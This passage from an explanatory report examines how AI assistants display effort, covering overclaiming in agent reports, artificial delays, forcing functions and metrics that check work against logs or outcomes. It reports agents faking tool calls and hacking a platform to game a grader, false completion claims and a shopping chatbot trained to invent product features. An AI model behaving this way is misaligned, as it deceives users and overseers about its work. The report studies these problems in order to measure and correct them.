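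Agents have also faked evidence for a grader. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the grader to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The incident shows that the agents were trying to deceive the grader, but not whether training had taught them to.

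The evidence that user approval causes overclaiming is less direct. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned from approval to report bookings it had not made, but its users were simulated. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval made wrong answers more convincing, though their study has the flaws described earlier. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may rate a report lower when it discloses a gap. If so, training on those ratings would discourage disclosure. None of these studies shows that the agents it tested learned to overclaim from users' ratings.

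Smyth and colleagues offer another possible explanation, in which graders never rewarded false reports. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, training can't distinguish a model that has learned to finish the work from one that has learned to say it did. The difference appears only later, when a task is long enough that finishing it takes much more effort than claiming to have finished.

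Some false reports are probably just mistakes. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent told a developer that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14 when it contained 10. An agent can also pass on someone else's error. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

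If agents are making ordinary mistakes, they should sometimes report less work than they did, but if training rewards the appearance of success, they should mostly report more. None of these studies appears to count underclaims. Yang and colleagues' collection of disputed claims can't show which explanation is right, because users have little reason to complain that an agent did more than it said.

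Developers now look for this problem in their own models. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the unwanted behaviors it found in coding work. OpenAI has also reported that it reduced o3's false claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, yet 94% of their reports on incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading.

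The training may still have had an effect, since nobody ran the same test on a version of the models without it. But the reviews in OverclaimBench were possible, though tedious, and a model that has learned to admit when a task can't be done may not have learned to admit that it stopped early.

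## Is it ever right to slow an answer down on purpose?

Slowing an answer down can be right if users do something useful during the wait and know why they are waiting. The evidence that such pauses help is mixed, and people often dislike the extra effort. A pause that only makes the system look thoughtful is much harder to justify.

Suppose a writing assistant takes nine seconds to comment on a difficult email. It may have finished after two seconds and held its answer back to make the advice seem considered, which changes only the user's opinion of the advice. It may have used the time to ask what the user thought was wrong with the email, which may improve the user's own judgment. Or it may have needed all nine seconds to read the earlier correspondence, and listed each message as it read it. That list gives the user true information about work that takes time anyway.

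### The case for a deliberate pause

Tan and colleagues found that a pause of several seconds slightly raised a chatbot's ratings for thoughtfulness. They call delay a "tunable design variable" and suggest that developers match it to the task, because people sent more prompts and gave better ratings on creation tasks than on advice tasks. But this difference between the tasks doesn't show that people doing them benefit from different pauses.

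The proposal draws on *positive friction*, a small deliberate slowdown that interrupts automatic reactions and encourages careful reasoning. For example, a learning tool could show a question during the wait, such as "What would you expect the answer to include?" Some participants used the wait to reread their instructions or plan their next prompt. But participants who waited longer did not report more effort, which is some evidence that the pause alone did not make them think harder.

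An older argument allows some deception of the user. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) define benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that researchers have concentrated on eradicating malicious deception and ignored the helpful kind. University of Michigan's *Just wait…trust me* (2017) gives the example of TurboTax, which plays a preset progress bar as if it were working through the customer's tax information. The delay is meant to build confidence in the product. The customer may well feel better for it, and the confidence does no harm if the return is correct, but the bar would look just as reassuring if the return contained a mistake.

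It is also hard to say whom a deception benefits. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes how electronic telephone exchanges in the 1960s sometimes misdialed. Engineers let these calls reach the wrong number instead of playing an error message, and most callers assumed the mistake was theirs and redialed. This spared callers an interruption, but also protected the phone system's reputation. Developers can gain from a deception whether or not it helps the user, and they usually decide whether it helps.

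### What users come to believe

Elgan (2026), in *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”*, objects that a tuned delay encourages people to believe a chatbot thinks like a person. He accepts that software has long used loading animations, but argues that nobody believes a progress bar is thinking, whereas many people increasingly believe chatbots are. Companies, he adds, can exploit the attachment that results. He wants researchers to correct the belief and developers to make answers as fast as possible.

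Elgan acknowledges that Tan and colleagues warned about undue trust in slow systems, but their warning goes further than he suggests. They say that novices may be more likely than experts to overtrust slow answers, and they cite work on "performative deliberation", in which a system simulates effort and users credit it with more reasoning than it did. They recommend that designers who use timing to influence users explain it or let users control it.

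That recommendation is hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' suggestion that writing tools might pace their replies. If ratings rose because people took the pause as a sign of thought, explaining the pause would probably remove the gain. They also suggest showing a message such as "analyzing your request…" during waits. That message would be true only while the model was still working on the answer.

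Artificial delay can also make real delays less informative. Reasoning models often take longer on hard questions, and much of the extra reasoning is real work, so users can treat a long wait as a sign that a question was difficult. If a developer adds seven seconds to easy answers, users can no longer tell which waits reflect difficulty.

Still, Elgan's rule that answers should always arrive as fast as possible is too strict, because some pauses help people catch mistakes.

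### Making the user think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

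When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing function. People with a forcing function also found the right ingredient more often, 27% of the time compared with 8%. However, people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so even with a forcing function, people given bad advice got the right answer much less often.

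Across all questions, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing functions (57%) as without them (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that people with a forcing function did about 5 points worse when the AI was right. So whether such a pause is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

Committing to an answer first did not work significantly better or worse than waiting 30 seconds. The wait may have been useful, but the message shown during it, "AI is processing the image", was false because the researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance. Participants might have done just as well if the screen had asked them to make their own guess during the wait, but the experiment didn't test that.

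Forcing functions don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested asking people questions instead of making them wait in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions. The group that looked for assumptions judged the drafts most accurately and the what-if group least accurately, yet participants found the what-if questions more helpful.

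The apparent finding that users preferred the worse design is fragile. Neither group differed reliably from the group with no questions. When the researchers adjusted for the tasks and for participants' traits, the order reversed, and the what-if design that users had preferred was the one with the most accurate group.

### What satisfaction ratings would remove

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that useful friction can lower ratings. The researchers asked 297 American workers to write two briefs with an AI assistant, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on launching hybrid work at a client company. For the first brief, about half used a *scaffold*, a set of panels that appeared before the AI wrote a draft. The panels had questions about what the brief should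 achieve and for whom, then helped the writer break the task into parts. The others had an ordinary chat window and document. Nobody had the scaffold for the second brief.

After the researchers removed the formatting, a language model scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. Briefs written with the scaffold scored 0.09 points higher, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. People who had used the scaffold also scored 0.07 points higher on the second brief, written without it, and gave the AI clearer instructions. Human raters scored the scaffold group about 0.4 points higher on both briefs. But they rated only 107 of the 594 briefs and saw the original formatting, so the scaffold group's more visible headings may have raised its scores.

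Three days later, 65% of the scaffold group members who replied could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Only about half of the participants replied, so this is weaker evidence than the scores.

But people who used the scaffold rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. They also found the work more demanding, at 4.7 out of 10 compared with 4.0. Kewenig and colleagues call this *productive friction*, support that makes the work feel harder but improves the result.

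The lower rating was not necessarily a mistake. People with the scaffold spent 28 minutes on the first brief and the others spent 16, so someone writing a routine memo might reasonably decline the extra planning. But participants rated the AI's helpfulness before they started the second brief, so they couldn't have taken the later benefits into account.

A company that chose features by such ratings would remove the scaffold, even though it improved people's work. It might also add a blank pause before each answer, since Tan and colleagues' participants gave slightly higher usefulness ratings after nine seconds than after two. That pause may only have improved their opinion of the AI.

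The conflict is probably common. A review of more than 100 studies, described in Communications of the ACM, found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more and liked the system more also did worse when its suggestions were wrong. But Buçinca and colleagues found that average trust was only slightly lower with the forcing functions (3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.91), and the difference could be due to chance.

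### What an honest progress display can contain

Designers don't need to add a delay when the work already takes time. An agent that builds an app or a video often runs for a minute or more. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call this a micro-wait in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. They interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Most said they often watched the agent for errors, but many found its reasoning trace hard to follow, and one said, "I don't know what it's doing."

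The researchers built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that picks out decisions the user never specified. If an agent building an app for a shared dinner chose a formula for the number of dishes, Sidecar would list that choice and link it to the relevant code. It waits until it has enough evidence before reporting any decisions. It also suggests ideas to explore and answers questions about the work so far, but it can't change the work.

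The team first tried to predict how long each wait would last, but the predictions were unreliable and tended to be too long. Sidecar instead uses the elapsed time to decide how many suggestions to show. Designers of progress displays could likewise show how long the agent has been running instead of an invented percentage.

Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without it. They spent 13% of the waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without. Their median rating for progress made during the wait rose from 2 to 5 out of 7, but mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running and could be stopped.

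The study did not measure whether the finished apps and videos were better, and five participants said novelty contributed to their interest. The results also cover the whole panel, so they can't show how much the list of decisions helped. A language model writes that list and could get it wrong. The links let users check it, but many may not bother. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with sourced answers, most people who had links never opened one.

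### Telling users the reason

One way to judge a delay is to ask whether it would still do its job if users knew the real reason for it.

| Practice | What users would learn | Would it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a finished answer for seven seconds | The answer is ready, but people think it more thoughtful if they wait | Probably not |
| Preset progress bar in tax software | The animation is not connected to the calculation | Probably not |
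| 30-second wait before a suggestion | Making your own guess first can help you catch the AI's mistakes | Probably |
| Planning questions before a draft | The questions take time but can improve the brief | Probably |
| List of an agent's decisions | Your instructions left these choices open | Yes |

These answers are mostly predictions, because none of the experiments compared the same delay with and without its real reason. Morales found that customers stopped rewarding effort once they saw it as persuasion, which supports the doubts about the pause and the progress bar. Tax software could pass the test by listing the checks it had run, which would give customers a better reason for confidence.

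A practice can pass the test and still be unpopular. Kewenig and colleagues expect people to decline a tool that feels less helpful, given the choice. One compromise is to let users turn on planning questions or a commit-first step in advance for important work, when they are more likely to think the effort is worthwhile. An honest delay can also be harmful. Tan and colleagues warn that even a short artificial wait could be risky in health care or other urgent work.

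A deception that fails the test is not always wrong. According to Pacific Standard, researchers have experimented with rehabilitation robots that understate how hard a patient is pushing, to help the patient get past a learned sense of weakness. Telling the patient during the exercise would defeat the purpose, but the patient could agree to the method beforehand, and a therapist could check whether it speeds recovery. A pause that only raises a chatbot's ratings gives users no comparable benefit to agree to or check.

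## How can metrics be tied to the work itself?

The most reliable way is to check the work, either by its result or by comparing the assistant's report with a log of what it did. That costs more than collecting star ratings, so companies will probably keep using ratings for most decisions. Ratings become more informative if users give them after they know the result, or if the company removes the effect of displayed effort from the score. But each of these methods can be gamed, and in at least one experiment a penalty meant to fix one bias made a model less accurate.

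### Checking outcomes and logs

A program can check some claims without a human judge, by looking up whether a reservation exists, running a test suite or listing the files an agent opened. In one of the security audits that Smyth and colleagues set up, Claude Fable 5 told the user it had "read the full service source", which had about 100 files. The log showed that it had opened 41. It reported none of the four planted defects. Three were in files it never opened, but the fourth was in a file it had at least partly read.

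No one could have found that last miss from the log alone. If developers rewarded agents for opening files, agents could learn to read one line of each. The log also has to come from the software that runs the agent, since an agent that writes its own log can falsify it.

Experts can audit the quality of the work, but only on a sample. Suppose they review 400 random answers from each of two versions of an assistant, and about a tenth contain a serious error. The margin of error is then about 3 percentage points for each version's error rate and about 4 for the difference between them. The audit would detect a large decline in quality but could miss a small one. The experts should also judge each answer without seeing what the assistant says about how careful it was, because confident wording made readers in Park and colleagues' experiment less likely to report errors.

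Sampled audits are harder to use as a training reward because they miss most false reports. Suppose a claim of a complete review earns 1 point unless an audit finds it false, and an honest admission of a gap earns 0.3. If experts audit 2% of reports and catch every false one in that sample, the penalty for a caught claim has to exceed 34 points before admitting the gap scores higher on average. If a program compares every report with its log, the penalty can be much smaller.

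### Asking again after the result

Users can judge some work well once they see how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested training a shopping chatbot on judgments made at that point. The chatbot could see the features of three products, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers, compared pairs of conversations and picked the one with better service. One version of the chatbot learned from judgments made right after the conversation, and the other from judgments made after the customer had chosen a product and found out whether it met their requirement.

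The researchers also scored what each customer ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

When the chatbot learned from immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose during training while the outcome score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it learned from hindsight ratings, satisfaction and outcomes improved together.

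The researchers then recruited 200 people online, half for each version of a chatbot based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after deciding (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

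Immediate ratings were slightly higher for the chatbot that misled people. Among its users, these ratings had no significant correlation with outcomes.

Liang and colleagues simulated the results because companies rarely want to wait weeks for every rating. The simulator must not learn about the product from the chatbot's sales talk, or a false claim could improve the simulated result. A simulator that never sees the conversation may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't raise its ratings by exaggerating.

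The shopping task was simple, with one requirement and prepared replies. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot could in principle avoid bad hindsight ratings by discouraging purchases. Buying nothing scored zero, so the trained chatbot's average outcome score of 0.43 shows that it did more than discourage purchases.

Hindsight helps with displays of effort only when the result shows whether the work was done. A customer discovers that the television lacks 8K, but may never learn that a claim to have double-checked a figure was false. In PersonaCUABench, simulated users rated failures slightly higher when the reports were inaccurate, and still did so after seeing the website.

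### Holding the display constant

Another approach is to keep the ratings as they are and estimate what they would have been if the answers had looked alike. The best-known example comes from AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compared models' answers with a baseline model's on 805 instructions. The baseline model's own win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed.

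Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a regression:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term represents how good the model's answers are in general, and the instruction term represents how its performance varies with the instruction's difficulty. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and its effect levels off as the difference grows. After fitting the formula to the recorded judgments, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. The baseline model's range of win rates narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%.

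A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting off answers to instructions the model handles badly. The regression might then attribute the losses to the answers' short length and discount them. Dubois and colleagues guarded against this by limiting how much of a model's performance the length term can explain.

The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters may like long answers too, so agreeing with them doesn't prove that the benchmark measures quality. The correction also removes any credit a longer answer deserves for being more complete.

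The effect of any one display on votes is also hard to estimate. In the compar:IA votes, Zilinskas and colleagues estimated that one standard deviation more bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning before adjustment, 19% after adjusting for other formatting, and 11% after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one model, mistral-large-2512, from 3rd place to 24th. Since the adjusted ranking isn't known to be more accurate, such a drop is best treated as a reason to inspect the model's answers. Style control also misses some displays, such as a short, unformatted sentence claiming that the assistant checked every figure.

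Differences in delivery are easier to prevent than to correct afterwards. *Worth the Wait?* found a penalty for answers that appear all at once. An arena could avoid this by collecting both answers in full, revealing them at the same pace, and showing reasoning panels for both or for neither. Visitors would have to wait for the slower model, and the arena would need to report response times separately because votes would not reflect speed.

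### Penalizing the display in the reward

Developers who train on preferences can subtract points for a display. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from making a behavior more common. They did this for agreement with a user's false belief, but the same derivation works for anything an answer either has or lacks. Let A be 1 if answer y has the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected reward is

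r_corr(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) × A(x, y)

λ(x) = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

As before, x is the prompt and β is the optimization pressure. The terms m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β·r) over the base model's answers with and without the behavior, respectively. If ordinary RLHF would not make the behavior more common, the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty keeps the behavior as common as it is in the base model while changing the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible.

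The earlier example of the list of checks shows why the choice of A is important. Take the version in which every checked answer includes a list and raters barely notice the checking. With the same bonuses as before and β = 4, the results are:

| | Real checking and a list | List without checking | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Training with no penalty | 22% | 45% | 33% |
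| Penalty on every list | 7% | 13% | 80% |
| Penalty only on lists without checking | 35% | 15% | 50% |

Penalizing every list removes most of the false ones, but also most of the gain in real checking, because training had favored checked answers largely for their lists. Penalizing only false lists preserves the advantage of honest ones, so real checking becomes more common than with no penalty.

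That better penalty requires a detector that can tell whether the checking took place. The detector can compare the list with the log when an agent uses tools, but it can only estimate from the text when a model just writes. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make errors that training may exploit. For instance, if the detector counted only specific claims, a model could learn to write something vague like "reviewed carefully" instead.

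They also derived their correction mathematically and have not tested it in training, although they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several drafts. The correction's goal is modest too, because if the base model often claims to have run checks that it didn't, the corrected model will do so just as often.

*One Bias After Another* tested a correction inside the reward model. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, then removed the component along the difference between the two averages before the model computed its score. This reduced the penalty on hedging, and the same method reduced biases about length and the order of answer options. It worked less well for sycophancy and for the styles of particular language models, which the researchers think involve more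 complex patterns. They did not try it on claims of effort, which could also be difficult because the same sentence can be honest in one answer and false in another.

### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

A model that can no longer earn points for one feature may shift to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this with a length penalty. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a widely used reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from its score for every 100 tokens. They trained four copies at each setting.

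| Penalty per 100 tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and a team that tested only multiple-choice questions would have seen no harm. But with the largest penalty, the model got many more trivia questions wrong while expressing slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

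The researchers attribute this to reward models favoring confident answers and the length penalty discouraging hedging, which would have made answers longer. They did not directly test whether training relied more on confidence after the penalty. Confidence rose only 4 points, while accuracy fell 15, so the evidence that the penalty reduced accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it made training rely more on confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at the largest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used one small model and one reward model.

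A simplified version of the mathematics shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the features of the base model's answers follow a bell curve. Removing a bonus of b points per unit of length then changes the average of any other feature by

−β × b × Cov(length, feature)

where the covariance is over the base model's answers. If longer answers tend to sound less certain, their covariance with confidence is negative, so removing the length bonus makes the trained model sound more confident. The reward for confidence hasn't changed. If longer answers also tend to be more accurate, accuracy falls.

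The effect therefore depends on which features go together in the base model's own answers. Reward-model benchmarks usually score a fixed set of answers written by other models, in which different features may go together. The researchers prove that no test on such a fixed set can certify a correction, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four base models for which every such test gives the same result. After training with the corrected reward, one model improves cleanly, one improves but picks up more of another bias, and two get worse, one of them by shifting to another bias.

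They found something similar when they re-tested a published length correction, using five reward models that each picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt. The correction was designed to remove the correlation between length and score across all prompts together, and it cut the average strength of that correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But picking the best answer means comparing answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With one reward model, the accuracy of the chosen answers to grade-school math questions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

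The method from *One Bias After Another* did better in the same test, improving results on general instructions for four of the five reward models. That ranking is less certain than the rival method's failures, because three researchers worked on both papers and did not tune the rival method for each reward model.

None of the 30 published works on correcting preference biases that the researchers surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. They recommend that anyone proposing a correction should:

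- use the corrected reward to train a model or select its answers, then measure the quality of what comes out
- measure other features of those answers too, at least length, confidence and sycophancy
- repeat the test with at least two base models from different families
- report whether the correction changed the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the optimization pressure
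- try weaker versions of the correction if quality falls

For displays of effort, the tracked features would also include claims of having searched or checked. Even a careful test can show only that the bias did not move to any of the tracked features.

### Whether users accept the right answers

Evaluators could replace trust surveys with a count of what users accept. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is a start, but it depends on both the users' judgment and the assistant's accuracy. If users accept every answer, false trust equals the assistant's error rate, so a new model that makes half as many errors will halve false trust even if its users are no better at spotting mistakes.

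Counting accepted right answers and accepted wrong answers separately avoids this problem. The difference between the two rates isn't enough. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations narrowed it from 11 points to 5, which looks like progress, but people accepted more wrong answers.

To use these counts, a company has to know which answers were right. It can pay testers to work through questions with known answers, including some that the assistant gets wrong. For real customers, it can audit a sample of past answers and see whether users copied, acted on or challenged them, since planting errors in their work would be hard to justify. Copying is an imperfect sign of acceptance, because a careful user may copy a figure to check it.

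An assistant could get people to accept fewer wrong answers by hedging everything it says. The separate counts would show this, because people would also accept fewer right answers.

### Counting what the answer cost

Two answers can be equally good even though one took the user an afternoon. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, propose scoring each session by its quality relative to the cost of the interaction:

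P = z(Q) − z(C)

Q is the quality of the finished work. C is the cost, measured as the number of tokens the user wrote plus half the number the AI wrote, because reading is usually faster than writing. The function z converts Q and C into standard deviations above or below the average for that task.

They applied this to 184 sessions in which people planned trips, analyzed tables or summarized research with an AI agent, and to 42 sessions in which people made charts with a chatbot. The best travel plans took between 854 and 60,324 tokens, a roughly 70-fold range.

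Most of the users' own ratings did not reflect this. With quality held fixed, only one of the six ratings, satisfaction with the agent, was reliably lower when the session had taken more effort (correlation −0.24). Confidence in the finished chart was higher in sessions that took more effort (0.41). People may treat their own effort as a sign of quality, much as they do with a poet's, although 42 sessions are too few to be sure. The six ratings also barely correlated with quality (−0.09 to 0.14). A language model scored the quality, but its scores agreed fairly well with those of two of the researchers.

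Under this measure, a display of effort such as a long list of checks adds to the cost, so it lowers the score unless it improves the work. However, the formula leaves out waiting time and the effort of checking an answer, and a judge impressed by the list could still restore the lost points by rating the quality higher.

Reducing the user's time and effort isn't always an improvement either. More thorough research summaries tended to come from longer sessions, while better charts tended to come from shorter ones. The agent asked a probing question in 44% of its turns in the best-scoring quarter of sessions, compared with 27% in the worst quarter. It asked about 1.8 such questions per session in both groups, but users did much more of the clarifying and correcting themselves in the worst sessions. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that penalizing an agent for every question could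 be a mistake. Imai and colleagues add that a tutor who gives away the answer saves the student time but defeats the purpose, so teaching quality should be judged by what the student can do later.

### A scorecard for a research assistant

Suppose the company behind a research assistant tests a new version, trained on more user feedback. The new version displays its searches in more detail and often ends with a note that it checked every figure. The company pairs each user metric with a check that should improve only if the work did. The numbers are invented:

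| User metric | Old → new | Check | Old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars on delivery | 4.1 → 4.3 | Stars a week later, after using the answer | 3.9 → 3.9 |
| Blind votes for the new version | 56% | Same vote with notes removed and equal pacing | 50% |
| Trust score (out of 100) | 70 → 76 | Right answers accepted | 80% → 84% |
| | | Wrong answers accepted | 45% → 54% |
| Users who believe the research is complete | 85% → 93% | Reports that match the log | 96% → 78% |
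| Users who return within a week | 40% → 42% | Returns when the new version hides its displays | 40% |
| Users who say it saved them time | 60% → 68% | Tokens and minutes per answer that passes an expert audit | Down 20% |

Every user metric improved, but the checks confirmed only the last gain, that the new version saves people time. The other gains seem to come from the display, and the false notes have made users more willing to accept wrong answers.

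The test of weekly returns is especially useful because it is cheap and involves no deception. The company hides the progress messages and closing notes from a random group of users, while the assistant still does the same searches. Any difference in ratings or returns between this group and the others is due to the display. Measuring a difference of two points takes thousands of users, so a small product may not have enough users to run the test.

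The company could then keep the faster model but have the software, rather than the model, write the closing note. The software would use the log to list the sources the assistant opened and the figures it compared with them. Users would still see a display of effort, but the assistant could improve it only by doing the work.

Some products have no equivalent of the log or the expert audit. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner, nobody can observe how the other choice would have turned out. A survey a few months later may reveal regret, but people tend to justify what they chose, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. People who seek emotional support want, in part, to feel heard, so a high rating partly measures the work. But it can't show whether they are coping better or only depending more on the chatbot. Experts can at least catch clear failures by reviewing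 a sample of conversations for harmful advice.

Ratings are still good evidence about things users can judge for themselves, such as whether an answer was clear, arrived too slowly or missed the question. Low ratings can also help experts choose which conversations to read first, as long as they also read a random sample of five-star conversations.
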